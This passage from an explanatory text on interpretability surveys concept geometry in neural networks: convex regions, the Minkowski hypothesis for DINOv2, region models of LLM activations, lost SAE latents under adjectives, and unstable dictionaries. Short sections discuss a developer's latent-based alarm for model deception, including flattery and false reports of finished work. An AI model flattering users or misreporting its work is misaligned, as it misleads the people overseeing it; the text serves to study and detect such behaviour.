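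However, Gärdenfors points out in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that "long" and "heavy" have no prototypes, although their regions are convex. These regions have no outer limit, since anything heavier than a heavy object is also heavy. Convexity alone therefore does not distinguish the region view from the sum view. The activations on one side of a linear probe's boundary form a convex region too, but the region view adds that a concept has a boundary on every side.

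Hernández-Conde argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that nothing guarantees convexity. His example is swans, which are white or black but not the grays in between. Gärdenfors replies that color does not define a swan, so people would call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way. He also says that convexity was only ever a prediction to test, and accepts that the nearest-prototype rule can produce non-convex regions if distances do not follow ordinary geometry.

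### Are categories convex inside neural networks?

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested the prediction in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical images. They took two activations that a network assigns to the same category, picked ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The convexity score is the share of these points that the network also assigns to that category. They also computed a score along chains of neighboring activations instead of straight lines, which suits categories that lie on curved surfaces.

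The categories were approximately convex in all five areas, and they generally became more convex when the networks were trained further on them. The networks also tended to recognize a category better after this training if it had been more convex beforehand.

Some of this convexity is unavoidable. A network's last layer picks the category with the highest linear score, and Tětková and colleagues prove that this rule always produces convex regions, so convexity is informative only in earlier layers. They also note that combining concepts with "and" preserves convexity, but "or" may not. If "bird" and "swims" are convex, so is "bird that swims", but "bird or bicycle" could form two separate regions. Their convexity scores do not measure whether a category has an outer limit.

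### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose a version with limits for the image model DINOv2, called the Minkowski representation hypothesis. A layer has a large set of archetypes, which fall into m separate groups. One group might cover kinds of animal and another the position in the picture. A mixture of archetypes is a weighted sum in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. All the mixtures within group i form a polytope Pᵢ, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. The hypothesis has three conditions:

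- The set X of a layer's activations is the Minkowski sum of the polytopes, X = P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m.
- Each activation x is a sum of mixtures from only a few groups. An active group i contributes zᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + …, where each a is an archetype, every z is at least zero, and zᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂ + … = 1.
- Archetypes in the same group tend to be active together, so a table of joint activity shows one block for each group.

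For a patch that shows part of a rabbit, the activation might be as follows (the weights are invented):

x = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.7 left + 0.3 center) + (0.9 foreground + 0.1 background)

This looks like the sparse sum of the linear representation hypothesis, except that the weights in each bracket must add up to one. Raising "rabbit" to 0.9 lowers "cat" to 0.1, and "rabbit" can never exceed 1. The concept "rabbit" is the region of activations whose animal part is close to the rabbit archetype, regardless of where the rabbit is in the picture.

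A Minkowski sum takes a point from every polytope, but most groups are inactive for any one activation. Fel and colleagues reconcile the first two conditions by explaining that different inputs use different groups, so the activations form a union of several smaller sums. This affects how the hypothesis can be tested, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, but a union of such sums may not be.

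### Why attention produces mixtures

DINOv2 is a transformer, like most language models, so its layers contain attention heads, which let each patch collect information from other patches. A head computes a value vector v for every patch. To update one patch, it also computes a score s for every patch and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

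These weights are positive and add up to one, so the head's output, α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, is a weighted average of the value vectors. If the value vectors are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), the output lies inside the triangle with those corners, whatever the scores are. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give (2, 1).

A layer multiplies the output of each of its heads by a fixed matrix and adds the results. The multiplication moves the corners of a head's polytope but leaves the mixing weights unchanged, so each head still contributes a point from a polytope. Fel and colleagues prove that the total therefore always lies in the Minkowski sum of these polytopes, and that the outputs fill this sum if each head can produce every possible set of mixing weights.

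The proof establishes only part of the hypothesis. A head computes its value vectors from the picture, so the corners of its polytope differ from picture to picture, but the hypothesis requires archetypes that many pictures share. A transformer layer also adds its input back to the attention output and applies a non-linear network, and the proof does not show that these steps preserve the polytopes. Still, the argument applies to any transformer, so it gives some reason to look for similar regions in language models.

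### The geometry of DINOv2

Fel and colleagues arrived at the hypothesis after finding that their dictionary for DINOv2 was not simply a set of nearly perpendicular directions. They compared its 32,000 atoms with random directions and with directions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Most pairs of atoms were nearly perpendicular, but strongly overlapping pairs were more common than in either comparison set. The atoms started out random, and training made them more alike. Some pairs, such as the atoms for white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions.

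Neither finding is strong evidence against the view that activations are sums. The activations may vary much more along some directions than others, and Fel and colleagues note that a dictionary would then put more atoms along those directions. An SAE also needs two opposite atoms to represent a property that runs between two extremes, because an atom's strength cannot be negative. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also stored some features in opposite directions.

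DINOv2 also represents position in an unexpected way. The model divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. Linear probes could identify a patch's exact place almost perfectly up to layer 8, but after that their accuracy collapsed. By the final layers, the directions for position had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet, suggesting that the model keeps only something like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. Three latents, for the left, right and bottom of the picture, were active throughout the dataset, although under the linear representation hypothesis latents should rarely be active.

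Fel and colleagues also found the three directions along which a single image's patches vary most, and colored each patch by where it fell along them. The colors changed smoothly across the picture, and the transitions often followed objects' outlines. In five pictures of snow leopards, matching parts had similar colors. The colors still changed smoothly after the researchers removed information about each patch's position in the image. They took this smoothness as a sign that patches are mixtures of a few landmark points, though a curved manifold could also produce it.

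### Three tests on image patches

Fel and colleagues tested each condition of the hypothesis on activations from DINOv2's last layer. To test for a Minkowski sum, they compared two paths from one activation to another. A straight line quickly moved away from all real activations, while a path through a chain of similar activations stayed close to them.

The result for chains is almost guaranteed, because each step of the path is a real activation. The result for straight lines is more informative, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the activations filled a convex region, since a line between two points in such a region stays inside it. The result fits the hypothesis only if the activations occupy just part of the full Minkowski sum, such as a union of smaller sums or the faces of the polytopes. A curved manifold explains the result at least as well.

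To test whether activations are mixtures, the researchers used archetypal analysis, which finds a few extreme points in the data and describes every other point as a mixture of them. About 10 archetypes per image were enough to rebuild the patches as accurately as the SAE did. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random point is almost never a mixture of a few others, so the patches of one image must occupy a fairly simple shape. But the SAE used the same dictionary for every image, while archetypal analysis could use different archetypes for each, so the result does not show that different images share archetypes.

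For the third condition, sorting the archetypes by which ones were active together produced clear blocks. The SAE's latents had shown no such clusters. Sorting can make even loose groups look like blocks, so this is mild evidence.

Fel and colleagues say these results are consistent with their hypothesis but do not prove it, because other geometries could produce the same patterns. They present the hypothesis as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis, and their evidence covers only one version of DINOv2.

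Another reason for caution is that the regions could be a product of how DINOv2 was trained, and a model trained differently might not have them. The training used two sets of 128,000 prototypes, one for whole images and one for hidden patches, and rewarded the model for matching a second network's assignments to these prototypes. Fel and colleagues say that this naturally favors activations that are mixtures of landmarks.

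The image model that Tětková and colleagues tested, data2vec, learns by predicting activations instead of matching prototypes, but its categories were still approximately convex. Matching prototypes is therefore not necessary for convex categories, though it could still be necessary for archetypes and Minkowski sums. Repeating the three tests on a model like data2vec would check this directly.

### One shape, two sets of concepts

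Suppose a layer satisfies the hypothesis exactly, and a researcher knows every activation it can produce. The researcher may still be unable to tell which polytopes the layer added together. A regular hexagon is enough to show this. Take the one with corners at (4, 0), (2, 3.46), (−2, 3.46), (−4, 0), (−2, −3.46) and (2, −3.46). It is the sum of three segments, and also the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions:

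| Shapes | Corners of each shape |
|---|---|
| Segment 1 | (2, 0), (−2, 0) |
| Segment 2 | (1, 1.73), (−1, −1.73) |
| Segment 3 | (−1, 1.73), (1, −1.73) |
| Triangle 1 | (0, 2.31), (−2, −1.15), (2, −1.15) |
| Triangle 2 | (0, −2.31), (2, 1.15), (−2, 1.15) |

A Minkowski sum of polytopes is the smallest convex shape that contains every sum of one corner from each, so only the corners need checking. Picking one end from each of the three segments gives eight sums. Six are the corners of the hexagon, and the other two both equal its center. For example, the corner (4, 0) is (2, 0) + (1, 1.73) + (1, −1.73). Picking one corner from each of the two triangles gives nine sums. Six are the same hexagon corners, and the other three all equal the center. With the triangles, (4, 0) is (2, −1.15) + (2, 1.15).

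Both descriptions use six archetypes, but they imply different concepts. With segments, the model has three properties that each run between two extremes, such as dark and light, near and far, and left and right. With triangles, it has two properties with three extremes each, such as animal, plant and object. The same activation, (4, 0), could mean "light, near and left" or "animal and red".

Fel and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. Even a rectangle can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, because any side is itself the sum of two shorter parallel segments. A triangle is less ambiguous because it can only be a sum of smaller copies of itself.

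Knowing how often each activation occurs could help distinguish segments from triangles. If the layer used only the corners of its shapes, each equally often and independently, a quarter of the activations would be at the center if the shapes were segments, and a third if they were triangles. But this works only if the researcher knows how often the archetypes occur together.

The activations of one layer may therefore not be enough to recover its concepts. A standard SAE receives only the summed activations, but the earlier steps of the computation contain more information. If two heads each produce a triangle, recording their outputs before the layer adds them would reveal the triangles. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers need signals from the whole network, such as attention weights and the outputs of individual heads.

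### Steering towards a point

If a concept is a region around an archetype a, steering has a natural endpoint at a. The experimenter can replace an activation x with (1 − α)x + αa, which leaves x unchanged when α is 0 and reaches the archetype when α is 1. Ordinary steering adds αv, where v is a fixed direction, and has no such endpoint. If the archetype is 5 units from x in the direction v, moving x by 5 units reaches it and moving x by 8 overshoots by 3, although a linear probe along v would give the overshot activation a higher score.

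Fel and colleagues suggest that overshooting may explain why steering with SAE latents often stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths. This pattern is not specific evidence for archetypes, because a large push in a straight line would also leave a curved manifold.

Moving an activation all the way to an archetype also has a drawback, because it replaces everything else in the activation. To turn a cat into a rabbit without moving the animal, the experimenter would have to change the animal mixture and leave the mixtures for position and depth alone. That requires knowing the separate polytopes, which may be impossible to recover from one layer, as the hexagon shows.

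### Local regions in language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions, using a statistical method called a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region k has a center μₖ and a table Wₖ of ten directions along which its activations vary most. An activation in that region is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

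where z is a list of ten numbers for how the activation differs from the center, and ε is noise. Each region is a bell-shaped cloud that thins out gradually, with no sharp edge. For any activation, the method computes the probability that it came from each region.

These regions are simpler than those of the Minkowski hypothesis. Their centers are averages instead of extremes, and the method assumes that each activation comes from one region instead of being a sum of points from several. Success with this method therefore supports the broad view that concepts are regions, but not the hypothesis that activations are Minkowski sums.

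Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations. Some regions were broad, such as one for genres of fiction, whose directions separated fantasy from detective stories. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National", with separate directions for sports leagues and government committees. Neighboring regions often had related meanings. For example, regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a larger neighborhood for emotions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% with all three. A broad concept may therefore be a union of regions, and such a union need not be convex.

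The researchers also measured how much of each description people could interpret, weighting each part by its size. The average was 0.96 for the regions and 0.29 for SAEs, but these numbers are hard to compare because the criteria differed. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if its published description fitted the text. The offset from a region's center counted as interpretable if the activation's nearest neighbors shared a concept that distant points in the region lacked.

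Experiments that change the model's activations provide better evidence. One set of tasks measures whether a method can isolate and then change a fact, such as which continent a place is in. On the continent task in Gemma, the regions scored 85.7%, an SAE scored 71.7%, and the best supervised method scored 84.2%. Using only the centers of the regions worked just as well, so the continent is encoded by which region an activation falls in. Another task required isolating the model's pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy on this task fell from 80% to 39% when the researchers used only the centers. The pointer depends on where an activation lies inside its region, so knowing the region is not enough for every concept.

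Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activations towards the centers, using the same formula as for archetypes. They scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. In Gemma, the median score was about twice as high as with SAE latents. The gains in Llama were smaller, and one layer was an exception. Prompting the models to discuss the concept worked better than either method.

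### Is deception one region?

In the earlier model with four features, the two lies have the same midpoint as the two honest answers. Any convex region containing either pair must include that midpoint, so lying and honesty cannot be separate convex regions in that model. Lying could still be a union of two regions, one for each way to lie, or a single region if the model also computes whether its answer differs from its belief.

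The developer could check this with the method of Tětková and colleagues. They would take the activations for two deceptive answers, such as flattery and a false report of finished work, and run the model from several points on the line between them. If the answers stay deceptive all the way, both kinds of deception may belong to one convex region. If the answers become honest in the middle, the developer should treat the two kinds as separate regions and collect typical examples of each. Nonsense in the middle would be harder to interpret, because the line may have passed through activations that the model doesn't normally produce, as it did in DINOv2.

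## Do features add up when concepts are combined?

If a concept is a list of features, a yellow shovel has every feature of a shovel plus the features of yellow things. The latents active on "shovel" should therefore stay active on "yellow shovel", and latents for "yellow" should also become active. Not all the other views imply this, so simple phrases can be used to compare them. The answer also matters for the deception alarm, because a latent that is active on "false report" but inactive on "false quarterly report" would be unreliable.

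### The lost-latent rate

Bolik and colleagues record which latents are active on a noun, put adjectives in front of it, and record which latents are active on the same noun again. Their measure is the share of the original latents that disappear:

lost-latent rate = (latents active only without the adjectives) / (all latents active without the adjectives)

In an invented example, "shovel" activates the latents "tool", "garden", "digging", "handle" and "metal". In "yellow shovel", the same word activates "tool", "garden", "digging", "yellow" and "plastic". Two of the original five, "handle" and "metal", are gone, so the rate of loss is 40%. The new latents do not count toward this rate. If concepts were lists of features, the rate would be zero.

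Some SAEs cannot reach a loss rate of zero because they keep a fixed number of latents active on every token. If that number is 50 and "yellow" brings in 10 new latents, 10 old ones have to drop out, which is a loss rate of 20% even if the model combines the two concepts perfectly. The GPT-2 dictionaries in this study work this way, so their losses are weak evidence about how the model combines concepts. The dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models use a threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary, so their results are more informative.

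Bolik and colleagues first checked that an SAE can pass such a test. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known, nearly perpendicular directions. They compared the latents active on a pair of features with those active on either feature alone. In 50 dimensions the two sets mostly matched, with overlap scores typically between 0.8 and 1. In 1,000 dimensions they matched once the SAE had roughly as many latents as there were features, and sometimes with fewer. Since the researchers made each pair by adding two vectors, this experiment tests only the SAE. It shows that if a model adds its features, a large enough SAE can reflect that.

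### Adjectives in real models

The main experiment used 200 nouns with five adjectives each, mostly describing properties such as color, size and condition, in sentences like "This is a yellow shovel." The noun comes after its adjectives, so the model can use them when computing the noun's activation. The experiment covered Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

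The nouns typically lost between 20% and 60% of their latents. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and adding four more raised the total by roughly 20 percentage points. Losses were smaller in early layers than in deeper ones, where a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents. Larger models also showed these losses.

Many of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. Bolik and colleagues checked this by applying the dictionary for the layer where a latent was missing to the activations of every earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was lower for latents lost in early and late layers. The share was about 40% in Llama and 80% in Mistral, although Mistral had dictionaries for only a few layers. The model may therefore have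 used these features and then stopped representing them, but this does not explain the latents that were never active.

The researchers also looked at the value the encoder computes for each latent before applying the threshold. A value near zero means the activation hardly extends in the latent's direction, while a strongly negative value suggests that something is suppressing the latent. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral, almost all were negative. The same mechanism does not seem to remove latents in every model.

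### Why the latents disappear

One possible cause is interference. Atoms overlap slightly, so adding "yellow" could push a "shovel" latent below its threshold by accident. Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 atoms to the noun's activation. In the Gemma models, mixtures with positive strengths caused losses as large as those from real adjectives, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the losses from adjectives grow with depth. The test also favored interference, because each mixture was as large as the original activation. Interference probably contributes to the losses, but it does not explain why they grow with depth.

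Feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, is another possible explanation. It requires the dictionary to have a suitable specific latent, which is plausible for a common phrase but less so for most pairings of the 200 nouns with five adjectives. Bolik and colleagues add that Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates to other designs. However, all the Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma and all the other designs were for other models, which weakens the comparison.

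A latent may also respond to a word's role in its sentence. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes four latents that are active on the word "growing". Two of them identify it as the "-ing" form of "grow", and together the four describe how the word is used in that text. Similarly, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and inactive in "This is a yellow shovel". Adding "yellow" would correctly turn this latent off, for a reason unrelated to shovels. Losses of this kind could help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect.

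### A sum can lose latents too

The lost-latent rate can be high even when activations add up exactly. Take the three evenly spaced atoms from the first hand-worked example, which sum to zero. Suppose "shovel" has the code (2, 1, 0), "yellow" has the code (0, 0, 1), and the activation for "yellow shovel" is the sum of the two:

2D₁ + D₂ + D₃ = D₁

The sparsest code for this activation is (1, 0, 0). The noun has lost one of its two latents, a loss rate of 50%, and the latent for "yellow" is also inactive. The effect should be weaker in real dictionaries, where atoms overlap much less than these three, but the example shows that lost latents do not prove that the model failed to add.

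Counting latents as only on or off can also exaggerate how much is lost. Suppose a noun has two latents with strength 10 and two with strength 0.2, and the threshold is 0.1. If an adjective lowers both weak latents to 0.05, the lost-latent rate is 50%, even though those two latents supplied only 2% of the total strength. Bolik and colleagues' near-zero group for the Gemma dictionaries includes values just below the threshold, so some of the losses could be of this kind. Weighting each latent by its original strength would show how many of them are.

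### Typical birds and overlapping latents

Human concepts have structure that a list of required features leaves out. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how well items represent their categories. People rated a robin as a very typical bird, and an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash. If being a bird only meant having every feature on a list, all birds would be equally good examples.

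In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with Rosch's ratings and those from a related study, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They first clustered the models' vectors for the items and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' best layers scored about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

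They then tested typicality by measuring the similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models, the rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality.

This test does not quite match the view that concepts are regions around typical cases, so the result may count against it less than it seems to. On that view, the center of the bird region is an average or extreme example of a bird, and the vector for the word "bird" may be somewhere else. Measuring each bird's distance from the center of all the birds would test the view more directly.

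Bolik and colleagues repeated both tests with latents. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If latents were closer to human concepts than raw activations are, this measure should have matched human judgments better. For Llama, the best layer's agreement with human categories fell from 0.43 with raw activations to 0.30 with latents. In the largest Gemma model, it rose from 0.40 to 0.44 with two of the six dictionaries but fell with the other four. Overlap between latents was also nearly unrelated to human typicality ratings, and it followed the similarities between the model's own activations more closely.

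These results are evidence against the idea that a set of active latents is a ready-made human concept. They are weaker evidence about what the dictionary contains, because the overlap measure ignores how strongly each latent is active, while the raw activations keep their magnitudes.

### Captions and images that nearly add up

Researchers can avoid the dictionary altogether by checking whether activations add. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, did this for CLIP, the model that gives images and captions similar vectors. They call a set of captions decomposable if each caption's vector is a sum of one vector per part, such as one for the color and one for the object. The change from red to blue must then be the same for every object:

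u(red car) − u(blue car) = u(red house) − u(blue house)

The vector for "green" is the average vector of all the captions that contain "green", minus the average vector of all the captions. It is called an "ideal word" because it represents what "green" contributes across many objects, not the vector for the word "green" on its own.

They tested ideal words on a collection of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. Comparing each photograph with the caption for every possible pair required 28,175 vectors and found the right pair 7.7% of the time. Adding ideal words required only 360 vectors and found the right pair 11.5% of the time. On a collection of shoes, the sums did slightly worse than the full captions, 10.8% against 12.4%. All these accuracies are low, but replacing the captions with sums either reduced accuracy only slightly or improved it.

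Addition can fail, as it does with the phrase "green house". An image generator given "a photo of a green house" produced greenhouses, but it produced houses painted green when Trager and colleagues gave it the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house". They also proved that a caption's representation is exactly the sum of its parts only if, for any given image, the model treats those parts as independent. The parts are not independent for a picture of a greenhouse, because "green" fits the picture mainly when it comes before "house".

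Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what a model needs in order to recognize familiar things in new combinations, such as a person sitting on a cat. They consider linear probes, one per concept, trained on only some combinations. The probes must work on all combinations and give the same probabilities whichever suitable training set is used. For concepts with two values and standard training, they prove that activations must then be sums of one vector per concept, and that changing one concept must shift the activations in a direction perpendicular to the shift from changing any other. They call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealization.

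Real models only partly meet these conditions. In CLIP and similar image models, sums of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. This score covers only the part of the activation that the probes use, so it does not reflect failures elsewhere. Models with higher scores were also better at recognizing unseen combinations, a correlation we would expect if adding features helps a model generalize.

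The evidence from captions and images is compatible with the loss of latents. CLIP's vectors represent a whole caption or picture, while Bolik and colleagues studied single words inside language models. More importantly, the set of active latents can change even when activations are approximately additive, as the example with three atoms shows.

### Do the effects of latents add?

A monitor might need to know how several latents jointly affect what a model does. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 strongest latents on each prompt, removed random subsets of them from the activation and measured how the output changed. The tasks included copying text and making verbs agree with their subjects. Ma and colleagues then fitted a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each latent.

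The formula ranked new subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across 18 combinations of model and task. Adding a term for every pair of latents raised this to 0.996. The dictionary's directions also gave more additive results than random rotations of them, which is some evidence that SAEs find meaningful units. However, the researchers estimated each latent's effect from its behavior in many combinations, so a high score does not mean that someone could measure latents one at a time and add up the results.

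Addition worked much less well for steering. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama's activations and measured the effect on a test of general knowledge. The additive formula's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with the measured effects, and including terms for pairs of directions raised it to 0.78. Features that the model itself has combined in an activation therefore seem to have nearly additive effects, while features that an experimenter adds often interact.

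### A separate code for combinations

Some researchers want to put interactions into the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that an ordinary SAE has two bad options for "Starbucks". It can use a single latent for the company, which hides the parts of the name, or it can use latents for "star" and "coffee", which would also be active on a text about coffee under the stars. Their decoder adds an extra direction for each pair of active latents:

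x̂ = (sum of zᵢDᵢ) + (sum of zᵢzⱼBᵢⱼ over pairs) + (similar terms for triples)

The product zᵢzⱼ is zero unless both latents are active, so Bᵢⱼ can represent what the combination means beyond its parts. The method builds these directions from a small shared set because storing one for every pair would take too much space. Classifiers that read concepts from the latents improved by about 8% on average, but reconstruction error stayed about the same. The extra terms may therefore organize the latents more usefully, but these results do not show that ordinary sums leave out much of the activation.

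Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the stronger proposal that a network stores two kinds of information in the same activations: which concepts are present (*feature identity*) and how they combine (*feature integration*). For example, "surprise" leads to joy when combined with "birthday" and to anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE together with a component that models combinations of latents, using the middle layer of one language model, OpenLLaMA-3B. Reconstruction error was 41% lower than with the SAE alone.

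Most of this gain seems possible without a second kind of code. In an earlier version, which added the new component after training the SAE, 95.5% of the correction came from weighted sums of latents, which an ordinary decoder already computes. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these sums. The joint version reduced a measure of damage to the model's predictions by 50.9% with the weighted sums alone and by 51.9% with interactions included.

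Claflin also found a unit in the new component whose effect on formal and casual words depended on how emotional the words were. The statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.027), and Claflin had picked the unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to these differences. The proposal is plausible, since some combinations, such as "green house", mean more than their parts, but this result is weak evidence for two separate codes.

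### The model, the dictionary or the count?

Bolik and colleagues' results refute the simplest version of the sum view, in which each active latent stands for a property and making a description more specific only adds latents. Activations could still be sums, in which case adding "yellow" to a description would change the activation by about the same vector whatever the noun is. The image and caption experiments partly support this.

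On the hierarchy view, a yellow shovel is a kind of shovel, so its activation should contain the whole "shovel" component. The dictionary could still lose a general latent through absorption, but absorption is unlikely to explain the loss of half of a noun's latents. On the manifold view, an adjective such as "old" moves the activation along a curve for age. As a latent for one stretch of the curve becomes inactive, its neighbor becomes active, so some loss of latents is expected. On the region view, something similar should happen if activations are Minkowski sums. The weights within a group of archetypes add up to one, so more weight on "yellow" means less on the other colors, while the weights in the group for kinds of tools should stay the same.

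Manifolds and regions therefore fit the losses better than lists do, but both predict that the lost latents should mostly concern the property the adjective changes. "Yellow" should affect latents for color and perhaps material, but not the latent for "digging". The lost-latent rate can't test this because it counts all latents alike.

Counting features as on or off probably exaggerates the failure, and overlapping atoms and absorption in the dictionary probably add to it. Part of the failure may also come from the model itself. Losses grow with depth, and many of the lost latents were active on the same noun in earlier layers, as we would expect if the model gradually replaces separate features with a representation of the whole phrase.

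Comparing raw activations would help separate these explanations. If the model adds features, going from "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should change the activations by nearly the same vector as going from "bucket" to "yellow bucket". If the changes match but latents still disappear, the problem is in the dictionary or in how the latents were counted, and weighting the lost latents by strength would help show which. If the changes differ from noun to noun, the model is doing something other than adding "yellow". The developer could run the same comparison on "false report" and "false quarterly report" before trusting any single latent.

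## Is there one correct set of features?

The experiments on lost latents took the dictionary as given. Another dictionary trained on the same model, with a different size or random start, might divide the activations differently. One dictionary might have a latent for false quarterly reports where the other has only separate latents for reports and falsehood. The developer would then want to know whether the model itself uses either division.

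In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). They tested dictionaries of different sizes for completeness and atomicity, mainly on GPT-2.

### A dictionary of a dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first one, instead of on activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The second, which they call a meta-SAE, had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each atom. It described the atom for "Albert Einstein" as a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It described the atom for the Android operating system as a sum of meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian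 cities.

In a test of these descriptions, a language model had to identify which of five latents a set of meta-latent labels came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The sparsity penalty may explain why large dictionaries contain latents that combine several features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every colored shape, but two must be active for each one. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent for "blue square". Training therefore favors the nine combinations, although the model has only six features.

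The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The rest could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The result shows that the Einstein atom overlaps with broader atoms, as the hierarchy view also predicts, but it doesn't show that the Einstein atom is just their sum.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

To test whether a smaller dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues added latents to it from a larger one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the latent supplies information that was missing. If the error rises, the two dictionaries overlap, so the reconstructed activation now contains the same information twice. In that case, the researchers replace the similar latents in the smaller dictionary with the new one.

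A dictionary of 1,536 latents, for example, had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in a dictionary of 768. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The researchers could turn the dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288 in four stages by adding the new latents and swapping the others, and each stage lowered the error on average.

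Some of the swapped latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain latents that are not atomic. An "atom" here is only a direction that a particular dictionary does not divide further. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

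### Training the same dictionary again

Uniqueness is simpler to test, because researchers can repeat the training with different random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the atoms and the encoder weights. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents.

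Many of the others were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest available match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A developer who trains only one dictionary could therefore miss a meaningful latent that would have appeared in another run.

Agreement rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents. Agreement was also higher among SAEs that penalize total activation strength than among those that fix the number of active latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

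Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that researchers can make dictionaries much more consistent. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in language models. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because a sizeable minority of latents could still have no counterpart when the average is high.

### Keeping atoms among real activations

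*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same instability in image models. In a standard dictionary for DINOv2, the second most important latent for "rabbit" in one run had no good match in another. The paper attributes this partly to the atoms being free to point anywhere, even in directions unrelated to any real activation.

The archetypal SAE requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first groups them into 32,000 clusters and takes weighted averages of the cluster centers. A relaxed version also lets each atom move a short distance from its average.

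On DINOv2, the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs was 0.93 for the relaxed version and 0.54 for a standard design. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Another test used collages of four objects, such as different gems, to check whether one latent could detect each object. Accuracy was 94% for the relaxed version and 81% for the standard one.

The published code starts each atom at one of the cluster centers, so runs that use the same centers begin in nearly the same place, which may explain some of their agreement. A method can also be stable without finding the model's features. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, gives the same answer every time on the same data, but those directions need not be concepts. The collages are better evidence because the researchers knew which objects the latents should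 detect.

### Why do the runs differ?

If concepts are sums of features, instability is a fault in the method. Training finds a good dictionary instead of the best one, and which one it finds depends on the starting point. Better methods should then make the dictionaries from different runs more alike, as longer training and archetypal atoms do.

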